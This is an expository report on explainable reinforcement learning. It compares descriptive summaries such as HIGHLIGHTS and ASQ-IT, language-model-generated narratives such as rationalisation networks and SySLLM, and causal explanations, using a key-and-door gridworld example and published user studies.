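# Descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

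## What a policy is and what three kinds of explanation say about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers have trained such agents to master board games and control complex physical systems. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action (or the probability of each action) in every situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell what rule it follows by reading its numbers. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, observe that these agents learn to act but don't learn to explain themselves.

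Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain an agent's behavior. Some methods produce clips or tables of what the agent did, some use a language model to write an explanation in prose, and others state what would change if the agent acted differently or faced a different situation. These explanations rest on different evidence and support different conclusions, though a user who asks "why did it do that?" might accept any of them.

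### An agent that fetches a key and opens a door

In Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, one of a family of small test worlds called MiniGrid, an agent moves over a grid of tiles. It has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. In *Unlock*, a simpler MiniGrid world also from the Farama Foundation, the agent only has to open a locked door.

A state is the situation at one time step: where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key and the door are, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is locked. MiniGrid gives the agent part of the state as a patch of 7 by 7 tiles, with three numbers per tile for the kind of object, its colour and its status (a door has status 0 when open, 1 when closed and 2 when locked). The actions include turning left or right, stepping forward, picking up an object and toggling a door. The reward is a number the environment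 returns. In *Unlock*, failure earns 0 and success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), which ranges from close to 1 for a quick agent to little more than 0.1 for a slow one. A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from running the agent.

Researchers write the policy as π, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward if the agent takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. This total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

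Suppose γ is 1, the limit is 70 steps, and the agent is facing the key. If it picks the key up now, its policy will open the door at step 15, so the Q-value of "pick up" is 1 − 0.9 × 15/70, or about 0.81. Turning left first wastes two steps, one to turn away and one to turn back, so the Q-value of "turn left" is about 0.78. The gap is small because the mistake is easy to repair. A large gap means that the choice matters in that state, and some summary methods use these gaps to choose which moments to show. But the Q-values an agent learns are only estimates. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's predictions from its behaviour and from the outcomes it obtains, and they criticise earlier work for conflating the three.

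A user can read the policy directly if the world is small enough. With the key and the door in fixed places, a room of 16 floor tiles has at most 16 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 256 states (position, heading, key in hand or not, door locked or open). Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, can keep a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The user finds the row for the current state and sees which action has the highest value. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives such a table as a simple example of a readable policy. If the key and the door can each be in any of 16 places, the table grows to about 65,000 rows.

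Beyond that size, engineers replace the table with a neural network, which computes its output from the state through layers of arithmetic. No single weight has to represent "holds the key" or "turn left at the door", and the effect of any one weight depends on the input and on the other weights. Someone who had all the weights could still work out exactly which action the agent takes in a given state by running the network. But that reproduces only one decision, without showing a pattern across states, and it leaves out the environment, which determines the next state.

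Even experts face this difficulty. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recall the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built the program, reportedly had no insight into the move until he investigated the program's calculations.

### Three kinds of explanation and their evidence

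A descriptive summary reports what an agent does, without any claim about why. Somebody runs the agent, records its behaviour, and then selects, counts or compresses the recordings. For the key agent, an invented example would be: "In 50 recorded episodes the agent opened the door 46 times, and in 9 of those it walked past the key before turning back for it." Anyone with the recordings can check that sentence, but the reader has to interpret the 9 episodes, and may see a habit, a blind spot or an accident of the room layouts. Admoni (2026) complains in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that many methods that describe a whole policy place a heavy burden of interpretation on the user.

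Generated narratives reduce that burden. The evidence is again a set of traces, but a language model writes the text, drawing on what it learned in training about keys, doors and the people who use them. The question here is how to put the behaviour into words. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), for example, a language model summarised the traces of agents run in MiniGrid. It wrote that one agent in the *Unlock* world "demonstrates a pattern of turning towards the nearest key or door once identified", and suggested in the same sentence that the agent was following a simple heuristic of minimising its distance to the target.

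The first half of that sentence is a description that the traces can confirm or refute, and the second half is a hypothesis about the rule behind the behaviour. Traces don't record heuristics, and an agent that turned towards whichever object it spotted first would leave the same traces in many rooms. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the later published version of the work, presents the language model's world knowledge as a strength of the method. That knowledge makes the text readable, but it can also introduce things that the agent never did, and the 2025 version warns of such hallucinations.

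A causal explanation describes what would change if something were different. The evidence for it comes from an intervention, in which an experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value and observes the result, or from a causal model, in which the result is calculated from equations linking causes to effects. An example for the key agent is "If the door had been unlocked from the start, the agent would still have fetched the key." An experimenter can test this counterfactual by putting the agent in a room that is identical except that the door is unlocked.

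That sentence describes what a decision depends on, while other causal accounts start from the action and follow its effects. For example, if the agent had not picked up the key, the door would have stayed locked and the reward would have been zero. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) answers "Why A?" and "Why not A?" questions about an action A by tracing a chain of variables from the action to the reward. The difference matters to a user because any agent in the room needs a key to open the locked door, but a claim that this agent's choice responds to the lock is about one policy and may be false of another.

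### Scope and truth

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the agent turned left at step 9, while a global explanation covers the whole policy, such as what the agent tends to do when it sees a key. *TREX* (2026) lists this distinction among those commonly used in the field, along with the one between intrinsic explainability, where the agent is built to be readable, and post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training. Summaries and narratives are mostly global. Causal accounts are more often local because a counterfactual changes something about a particular situation, though an experimenter can repeat the same intervention in many states and average the results.

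Even many local explanations together can miss what a user most wants to know. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of all queries with *The Final Countdown*. The song itself is fine, so explaining any single choice doesn't reveal the problem, which is how often the recommender plays it. They propose treating a behaviour as a number, m(π), computed from the policy's action probabilities, that is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the key agent, m(π) could be the average probability of "pick up" over a fixed set of states in which the key is in front of the agent and the door is already open. A user can then ask why that number is high. Conversely, a global statement such as "The agent takes the short way to the key" may hold in nearly every episode but be wrong about the one the user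 is asking about.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the agent, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. Suppose an agent is trained only in rooms with locked doors. It might learn to fetch the key only when the door is locked, or to fetch any key it sees. These two policies can produce identical traces in locked rooms, so "the agent fetches the key because the door is locked" sounds equally plausible for both, but it is faithful only to the first. Observing the agent in even one room with an unlocked door might show which policy it learned, but more footage of locked rooms will not.

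Admoni measures how faithful language models' explanations of their own answers are by checking whether the features an explanation emphasises are the ones that drive the decision. On a large benchmark, this alignment was largely unrelated to the models' accuracy on the task. The result may not carry over to gridworld agents, but it is evidence against treating good performance as a sign of a good explanation. An explanation can also be unfaithful when every statement in it is true. For example, a reel of the key agent's ten fastest episodes gives a false picture of the policy, even though every frame is accurate.

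### Where the three kinds sit in the field's own schemes

This report uses a working division of explanations into descriptive summaries, generated narratives and causal accounts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify the methods. Some earlier surveys sort them by scope and timing, and others by the part of the learning problem that an explanation draws on. Dazeley and colleagues base their framework on a psychological model of how people explain behaviour.

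Researchers disagree even about what the field includes. Rachum and colleagues combine three surveys into a list of five things one might explain: an action, a trajectory, the policy, the agent's objective and the course of learning. They set aside methods that mainly aim to summarise a policy, because they want answers to "why?" questions. That standard would rule out most descriptive summaries.

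Saulières sorts methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain the policy (176 works), a single action (90) or a particular sequence of interactions (13). Most descriptive summaries explain the policy and belong to a group of 29 works on policy summary. Thirteen of these show the user selected sequences of states and actions. Six works in the same group use SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input feature contributes to the output by considering what happens without that feature. These six are closer to causal accounts because they examine how the output depends on the input.

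Causal accounts appear in several places in the scheme. Five works under actions use causal models to work out what an action leads to, and six under sequences compare what the agent did with a run in which one or more actions differ. Generated narratives have no separate heading. The survey covers papers up to 2024, so it does not include SySLLM, which appeared in 2025. The most similar works it covers are two papers by Ehsan and co-workers from 2018 and 2019, who collected people's explanations for pairs of states and actions and trained a model to produce explanations from them.

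The word "generative" can be confusing here because it has another use in the field. Saulières describes five works that look for a counterfactual state, one close to the current state in which the agent would have acted differently. Three of them produce an image of that state with generative adversarial networks, models that learn to synthesise realistic data. In one example from the game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right, and the method has to find a similar screen on which it would move left. One of the networks produced a screen with no Ms. Pac-Man on it. These images are an attempt at a causal account, since they are meant to show which change of input would alter the action, whereas a generated narrative is prose about traces.

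The three kinds also overlap, and the form of an explanation is a poor guide to its kind. A causal explanation can be written in sentences, and a language model could easily put the chain from picking up the key to the reward into English. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a framework that also answers users in natural language, but it uses its language model to interpret the user's query. The answers list conditions on the state that go with particular actions, and the framework evaluates them against the recorded data. They are descriptive summaries because of the evidence behind them, even though they are written in sentences.

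Descriptive explanations, which summarize traces, are harder to separate from causal ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a system that finds its causal graph by causal discovery, inferring from patterns in data which variables influence which. No expert specifies these links, though somebody must first divide the environment into variables. Saulières notes that the data are the agent's interactions with its environment, so the system can draw causal conclusions from the same kind of record that a descriptive summary uses. How far to trust those conclusions depends on the assumptions behind the inference and on how varied the record is. If the key agent always picks up the key as soon as it faces it, no trace shows what happens when it does not, and any prediction from the fitted equations for that case is extrapolation.

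## Descriptive summaries: selecting and compressing observed behaviour

A trained agent can produce far more behaviour than anyone will watch. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recorded 10,000 steps of play from each of three agents and showed viewers about 1% of each recording, in five short clips. This approach needs a rule for choosing the clips. The alternative is to compress the whole recording, by grouping similar situations and counting what the agent does in each, until the behaviour fits into a sentence or a diagram. Both approaches discard information, and a user who doesn't know what is missing can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

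### HIGHLIGHTS: clips of the moments with most at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, chooses clips by how much depends on the agent's next action. The program runs the agent in simulation. At each step it takes the agent's Q-values for the current state s and computes the state's importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all actions a that the agent could take. The program keeps a list of the most important states so far. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if the new state is more important. Each state on the list comes with a clip of the surrounding steps, because a viewer learns little from one second of a car on a road.

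Huber and colleagues report that the 2018 experiments used 50 simulated games and five clips of 40 steps each, with 10 of those steps following the important state. After the program adds a state to its list, it skips the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap. This means it can miss a more important state that comes shortly after a less important one.

Suppose the key agent's room also has a pit, and falling in ends the episode with a reward of −1. The other rules and the 70-step limit stay the same. The table gives invented Q-values for four of the agent's actions in three states.

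| State | Turn left | Turn right | Step forward | Pick up | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the key | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Holding the key, facing the pit | 0.743 | 0.717 | −1.000 | 0.730 | 1.743 | 0.013 |
| On a ledge that is giving way | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0 | 0 |

In front of the key, a wrong action delays the agent by a step or two. At the edge of the pit, one action is fatal and the others only affect how long the agent takes to reach the door. On the collapsing ledge, the agent falls whatever it does, so the best and worst actions are equally bad and the state's importance is zero. HIGHLIGHTS would show the agent at the edge of the pit and leave out the ledge, although a user deciding whether to trust the agent would surely want to know that it sometimes ends up there.

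The moment before the fall, when the agent steps onto the ledge, may not score high enough to bring the fall into the clip, because the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. An agent that steps onto a bad ledge usually does so because it rates that step highly, say at 0.80. If it rates the alternatives at 0.74 or better, the state scores at most 0.06. The formula therefore works best for dangers that the agent's estimates already reflect, and it can miss others.

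HIGHLIGHTS can also fill all five clips with the same kind of scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already on the list and replaces that state if the new one is more important. An unusual scene of moderate importance can then stay on the list, because no similar scene displaces it. To measure similarity, Huber and colleagues used the plain distance between screen images, and they rejected candidates that were too close to a clip they had already chosen. They set the cut-off so that only about 3% of randomly paired screens would count as too close. This measure is crude, because moving one ghost next to Ms. Pac-Man changes few pixels but may greatly change her chances of survival.

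Amir and Amir tested both versions on 88 people recruited online, 40 in one experiment and 48 in the other. Participants watched summaries of two Ms. Pac-Man agents and picked the better player. They did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly sampled clips or the first clips of the recording. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further, mainly on the pair of agents closest in skill.

Huber and colleagues changed the formula for a harder version of the game. The original experiments used a Pac-Man with four actions, while their Atari version has nine, some of which overlap ("left" and "up-left" often have the same effect). Two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions, so the Q-values for those actions were based on little experience and could be arbitrarily low. This made the lowest Q-value meaningless, so they subtracted the second-highest instead.

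In the last column of the table, the edge of the pit now scores 0.013 for the key agent, no more than facing the key, because several safe moves are almost equally good. The new formula gives high scores to states in which exactly one action is right, but not to those in which exactly one is fatal. Overlapping actions are still a problem because when "left" and "up-left" are equally good, the gap between the best two actions is close to zero however much is at stake.

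### Other rules for choosing what to show

Random sampling is also a selection rule. A situation's chance of being selected is proportional to how often the agent meets it, so random sampling is the fairest guide to typical behaviour but a poor guide to rare behaviour. If 2% of possible clips contain a certain kind of danger, five random clips have about a one in ten chance of including it.

Other researchers select "critical states", but they define the term in different ways. Huang and co-workers (2018) used a measure of importance similar to the one in HIGHLIGHTS, and such summaries have helped people decide whether to trust an agent in particular situations. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), Liu and co-workers (2023) define critical states as regions in which the agent always takes the same action. This definition picks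 out consistent behaviour whether or not the choice of action matters, so it would include an empty corridor in which the key agent always walks forward. It leaves out situations in which the agent's behaviour varies, which may be the ones a supervisor should worry about.

Lage and co-workers (2019) instead judge a summary by how well viewers can work out from it what the agent does in situations it doesn't show. Testing thousands of candidate summaries on people is impractical, so they use a program in place of viewers. The best summary is the one from which the program reconstructs the agent's policy with the fewest errors. Errors in frequently visited states count for more.

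The result depends on which program stands in for the reader. An imitation learner maps states directly to actions. An inverse reinforcement learner infers a reward that would make the observed actions sensible, then predicts actions that would earn that reward. Suppose a clip shows the key agent walking left to a key. In a new room with the key on the right, a simple imitator might predict another walk to the left, while the inverse learner would infer that keys are worth reaching and predict a walk to the right. In the studies that Huber and colleagues review, people predicted an agent's actions better when the stand-in matched the way they reasoned, but they may reason differently in different contexts. A summary built with a mismatched stand-in can therefore leave out clips that the reader needs.

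Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein present a Bayesian version of this idea, policy summarisation by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. In general, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with probabilities for several candidate rewards and updates them with each demonstration. A clip of the key agent picking up the key fits both "reward for holding the key" and "reward for opening the door", so it barely changes the probabilities. A clip of the agent carrying the key to the door favours the second candidate, so it would be more useful in a summary. However, no choice of clips can identify the true reward if it is not among the candidates.

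*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) argues against reconstruction as the goal of summaries for people who supervise an agent and can take over from it. A self-driving car that drifts between lanes on an empty road is driving badly, but the drifting affects neither safety nor arrival time. Empty roads are common, so a summary built for reconstruction has to include clips of them, even though a supervisor gains nothing from watching them.

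Menkes and colleagues proposed three scores for a summary and tested one of them on users. A program f learns to predict the agent's actions using only the clips in the summary. The score is the average of log P(a | s) over states s that f hasn't seen, where P is the probability that f gives to the agent's action a. If f always gives the agent's action a probability of 0.9, the score is about −0.11; at 0.5 it is −0.69. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose 5 episodes out of 1,000, so they search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the better candidates.

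The trial used a driving agent that was competent in three lanes but only accelerated, or only braked, in the leftmost one. The 160 participants saw five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary, then chose which of two paused scenes they would take the wheel in. Those who saw the high-scoring summary made better choices (p = 0.02). This is encouraging, but the trial compared good and bad summaries by the same score, so it gives little evidence about whether either would beat HIGHLIGHTS or random clips. The score also averages over ordinary driving, so the objection about the empty road applies here too.

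### How the choice of clips changed what viewers understood

Huber and colleagues provide the best evidence here that selection matters to viewers. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The researchers therefore knew what each agent had learned to pursue, and could check the viewers' answers against this.

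The researchers divided 133 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk into four groups. Two groups saw random clips and two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. One of the two groups for each type of clip also saw saliency maps, overlays marking the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision. The researchers blacked out the game score in every clip. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right objects and losing them for wrong ones. They then chose which agent in each pair they thought played better.

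| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Random clips with saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for naming objects | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had its clearest effect on naming objects, where it beat random clips both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also beat random clips on choosing the better agent without maps (p = 0.014), but with maps the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). People who saw only random clips scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned next to nothing about which agent played better.

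Saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these scores, and most participants didn't mention them when they justified their answers. The maps may have improved written descriptions of strategy for people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088). The shorter conference version, also titled *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, suggests that clips are better for recognising an agent's goals and saliency maps for recognising what information it uses.

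I(s) may have contributed to that success. Moments with a lot of reward at stake tend to have the rewarding objects on screen, so a viewer who sees the agent heading for power pills in clip after clip can make a good guess at its goal. Outside such an experiment, however, there is no known correct answer to check that guess against.

### Compressing behaviour into conditions, graphs and trees

Clips leave out nearly all of the recording, whereas Hayes and Shah (2017) use all of it to answer questions such as "When do you pick things up?" A programmer first defines predicates, which are yes/no statements about a state, such as "the agent is facing the key". The program describes each state by the predicates that are true in it. It then looks for a short logical formula that is true of the states in which the agent took the action and false of the others. A template converts the formula into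 a sentence.

Suppose three predicates describe the key agent's situation: it is facing the key (F), the door is locked (L), and there is a wall on its left (W). In recordings from locked rooms, the agent picks up the key in two combinations, "F and L and W" and "F and L and not W". These differ only in W, so the program can merge them into "F and L". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm repeats this step until nothing more can be merged, then keeps the fewest terms that cover all the cases. The resulting answer is "The agent picks up when it is facing the key and the door is locked."

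The recordings contain no unlocked doors, so that sentence is not evidence that the agent responds to the lock. If the program is allowed to assign either outcome to combinations that never occurred, it can merge L away too, and the answer becomes "The agent picks up when it is facing the key." Both sentences fit every recorded step but differ about unlocked rooms. A software setting determines which one the user reads.

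The computation needed for minimisation also limits the method in practice. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, report that in the worst case it grows with 3ⁿ ÷ ln n for n predicates, so going from 10 to 20 predicates multiplies it by about 45,000. Shortening the formula can also make it less accurate. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) note in *ASQ-IT* that it covers most of the states relevant to the question, but not necessarily all. They also point out that Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on examples and did not test it on users.

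A formula of this kind describes one action at a time. To describe how behaviour unfolds, researchers build policy graphs, also known as abstract policy graphs. Each node is a group of states, again defined by the predicates. The program counts how often the agent takes each action in a node and where it ends up. It then labels each arrow from node s to node s′ with the resulting proportion, an estimate of P(s′, a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′.

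The choice of predicates strongly affects what such a graph shows. If one node contains every state with the key in view, the key agent might step forward in 60% of cases, turn left in 20% and turn right in 20%, which looks like random choice. If that node is split by whether the key is ahead, to the left or to the right, each new node may have a single action with a probability near 100%. In that case, the coarse grouping had hidden regular behaviour. But adding predicates soon makes the graph unreadable, since 5 predicates allow up to 32 nodes and 10 allow up to 1,024. A graph that records only single steps can also suggest routes that the agent never takes, by joining the beginning of one episode to the end of another.

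Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe this trade-off as one between reliability (whether the explanation is true of the agent) and interpretability (whether the reader can use it). They propose measuring both and redesigning the predicates until the balance is acceptable. A decision tree can also choose the predicates automatically, based on differences in what the agent does, but the resulting categories may mean little to a reader. For example, the tree might split "high sugar" from "low sugar" at an arbitrary value.

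Their own graphs also include intentions. A user proposes a possible desire for the agent, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the method calculates how strongly the agent intends to fulfil it at any moment. The user can then ask what the agent wants to do, how it plans to do it, and why it would take a certain action. If no proposed desire fits the behaviour, the user can suggest another. A separate setting controls how much commitment the method requires before it attributes an intention.

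This is only partly a descriptive summary, because the counts behind the graph are observations but the user supplies the desires, and the same recordings can fit more than one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that reading human motives into an agent can lead to self-deception. Their numbers can rule out a desire that doesn't fit the behaviour, but when a desire does fit, the numbers can't show that the agent's network contains anything corresponding to it.

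Decision trees are the most common surrogate for a policy, with 17 works in the survey by Saulières, against nine for graphs and five for programs. Distilling an existing policy into a tree means recording many pairs of states and actions and training the tree to predict the action from the state. Each path through the tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the agent holding the key?" and "Is the door straight ahead?", that ends in an action. A user can follow a single path to understand one decision or read the whole tree as a description of the policy, and a language model can turn the tree into prose.

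A tree with few questions is easy to read but gets some decisions wrong. Adding questions corrects errors but eventually makes the tree as hard to follow as what it replaced. Fidelity is usually measured as the share of recorded decisions on which the tree and the agent agree, but a tree can score high and still fail at the task. Suppose the key agent takes 15 steps in each of 100 episodes, and one step in each episode is picking up the key. A small tree that gets everything right except the pick-up agrees with the agent on 1,400 of 1,500 decisions, or 93%, but would never open a door if put in control. Adding the question "Is the agent facing the key?" would fix this. Adding several questions about which way the agent turns when both ways are equally short might raise the agreement by as much, but would tell the user nothing useful.

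Running the surrogate in the agent's place is therefore a worthwhile second test. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that agents built from policy graphs have behaved comparably to the originals. Even when overall results are similar, the surrogate and the agent may make different decisions in particular states, and for those states the explanation describes only the surrogate.

### Summaries for teams of agents

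Boggess and colleagues summarise the behaviour of teams, such as search-and-rescue robots, in which each agent has its own policy and sees only the part of the grid around it. The agents act without a common clock, so the summary has to show which tasks came before others and where the order is unknown.

The program represents the recorded tasks as a Hasse diagram, a network of arrows showing the order of things that are only partly ordered. Each task becomes a node that lists the agents who completed it, and an arrow links each agent's consecutive tasks. The program then deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. If robot 1 clears rubble and then helps to lift a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same beam, arrows run from the rubble and from the fire to the beam. No arrow connects the rubble and the fire, because the recordings don't show which came first.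 When the program answers users, it keeps this uncertainty by distinguishing tasks that "must" precede the one in question from tasks that "may" need to.

The diagrams are much smaller than the policy graphs they were compared with, but each diagram describes one episode, while the graphs cover 100. For nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes and about 8 arrows on average. The comparison method, which draws a policy graph for each agent and puts the graphs side by side, needed 534 nodes and 525 arrows. All 100 episodes gave different diagrams in this setting, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest using the most frequent diagram as a representative, but here no diagram occurred more than once. The diagrams did fall into only six types by number of arrows, so they had some regularity that a summary could capture.

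Twenty participants, recruited through university mailing lists, answered six questions with each method. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and in what order tasks had to happen. Participants got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new summaries as more complete, and gave the two methods similar ratings for understanding, satisfaction and trust. The new summaries were shown as a table of which robots did which task and a list of ordering rules, both drawn from the three most frequent plans, rather than as bare diagrams. Some of the gain may come from that layout, which makes the answers to such questions easy to find.

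A second study, with 21 participants, tested the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. Participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with the new answers on all three kinds of question (p ≤ 0.01 for each) and rated them higher on all seven scales. The comparison answers left out uncertain conditions, so the study mainly shows that including them helps. Including them can also make an answer long. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the "when" explanation contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain ("may") conditions.

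### From watching clips to asking for them

How much a user can conclude from a summary depends on how the behaviour was sampled. Randomly chosen episodes can be used to estimate how often something happens. If the key agent opens the door in all 50 recorded episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the common rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of episodes. This estimate applies only to rooms like the recorded ones. Clips chosen for their importance can't be used to estimate frequency. Five narrow escapes in a HIGHLIGHTS reel could be the only five in 50 games or five out of hundreds, although they do show how the agent acts when, by its own estimates, a lot is at stake.

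Viewers don't necessarily make these allowances. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues showed people a summary of an agent's behaviour, then asked them to pick out that agent from others with different policies. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to pick an agent that collided, regardless of its speed and lane changes. Viewers also have to supply the agent's goals and reasons themselves.

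ASQ-IT, by Amitai and colleagues, deals with part of this problem by letting users choose the clips. Each frame in its library of recordings is labelled with expert-defined predicates, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". Users choose from drop-down menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For a simulated motorway, the menus allow 30,000 different queries. A user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind anyone.

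The system translates the choices into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Its operators include "eventually", "always", "next" and "until", so "lane 1 until behind" describes a clip in which the agent stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car. To find a match, the system reads the recording forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then backwards to find where that clip starts. It reads each frame at most twice, so the search time grows in proportion to the recording's length.

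Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the system. They recruited 40 people online, who matched queries to clips or descriptions in multiple-choice questions with four options. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Nearly all the errors came from mixing up relations such as "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

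The comparison with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was much smaller. Thirteen graduate students tried to find out what made a driving agent switch from normal driving to ramming other cars. The trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Four of the ASQ-IT group and one of the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group ended with the exact trigger, and the average final scores were 1.88 and 1.4 out of 3, respectively. The groups are too small for a statistical test. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group had also made better initial guesses, and four of its five members had thought of the right trigger before they used the system for that task.

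How the two groups worked is more informative than their scores. ASQ-IT users could query a suspected trigger and then query similar situations without it, and six of the eight revised their first hypothesis. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users had 40 clips and could not request a particular case. Three of them replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one. "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence," one of them said. They also complained that the clips clustered around crashes and often missed the event that triggered the dangerous driving. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then moving on to queries.

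A query can also bias the sample. One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, to see whether the agent would fail to get there. The system returns only clips that satisfy the query, so every clip showed the agent reaching it. To see failures, the user has to specify the start and leave the end unspecified.

The library is also still limited to what the agent happened to do. If a key agent had only been in locked rooms, a request for an unlocked door would return nothing. An empty result could mean that the agent never behaves in a certain way or that it never met the situation. To find out which, somebody has to build the room and run the agent in it.

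## Generated narratives: from traces to written text

A user who finds the right clips with ASQ-IT still has to work out what the clips have in common and put it into words. With a generated narrative, a language model writes the text. Designs differ mainly in what information the model is given about the agent. Anything else it writes about must come from its instructions or its training data.

### Rationales learned from people thinking aloud

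In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to explain the moves of an agent playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog dodges cars and crosses a river on floating logs. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their transcribed remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 action-remark pairs.

The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences. Each rule depends on a triple (s₁, a, s₂) of the situation before the move, the move, and the situation after it. With the grammar, they knew the correct kind of sentence for every triple, which they could not have learned from free remarks alone.

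The network, an encoder-decoder of the kind used in machine translation, learned from the grammar's sentences. The encoder turns the triple into numbers, and the decoder writes a sentence from those numbers one word at a time. On triples kept out of training, its sentences matched the right grammar rule in about 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map. This shows that the network had learned which remark fits which situation, but it doesn't show how the agent chose its moves.

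Ehsan and colleagues call the output a rationalisation, an explanation of the agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and they state that it need not reflect the agent's real decision process. They defend this by arguing that people often lack access to their own reasons too. When pressed, people make up a plausible account on the spot, and listeners still accept it as some insight into the speaker's mind.

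The analogy with human rationalisation is weaker than it looks. People can learn something from each other's rationalisations because they see the world in similar ways and want similar things. Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that reinforcement-learning agents do not learn to play Frogger the way people do, so a human player's reason for a move is a poor guide to why the agent made it.

The network's input contains only the triple, without the policy's Q-values or weights. Two agents that make the same move in the same situation therefore get the same explanation, even if they chose the move in different ways. For example, only one of the two key agents described earlier responds to the lock, but in a locked room a network of this kind might write "I picked up the key so that I could open the door" for both. More training data would not help, because the input is the same for both agents.

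The group's next paper, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), added the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left to the input. The researchers also varied the input to get different styles of rationale. They suggest that one natural choice is to give the generator the same window on the game that the agent needs to learn. Changing the generator's input changes the style but not the agent, so a generator that receives the number of lives can write about being careful with the last one even if the agent's policy ignores lives.

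### SySLLM: from recorded episodes to one summary

Large language models have already learned from large amounts of text, so researchers don't need to collect remarks from players. SySLLM uses one to describe a whole policy. It starts with two captioners, programs that turn observations and actions into words. For MiniGrid, Admoni and colleagues wrote fixed rules that turn an observation into a list of visible objects and their positions relative to the agent, as in "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left." An action becomes a phrase such as "move forward".

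The captioner fixes the vocabulary, which makes some patterns easier to find than others. A language model can easily tell from such captions that an agent turns towards keys, but it would have much more trouble noticing that the agent keeps returning to the same tile, because it would have to reconstruct the route from a long series of turns and steps. The captions also leave out how probable each action was. A right turn that the policy makes with probability 0.55 is described in the same words as one it makes with probability 0.99, and the difference shows only if similar situations come up many times.

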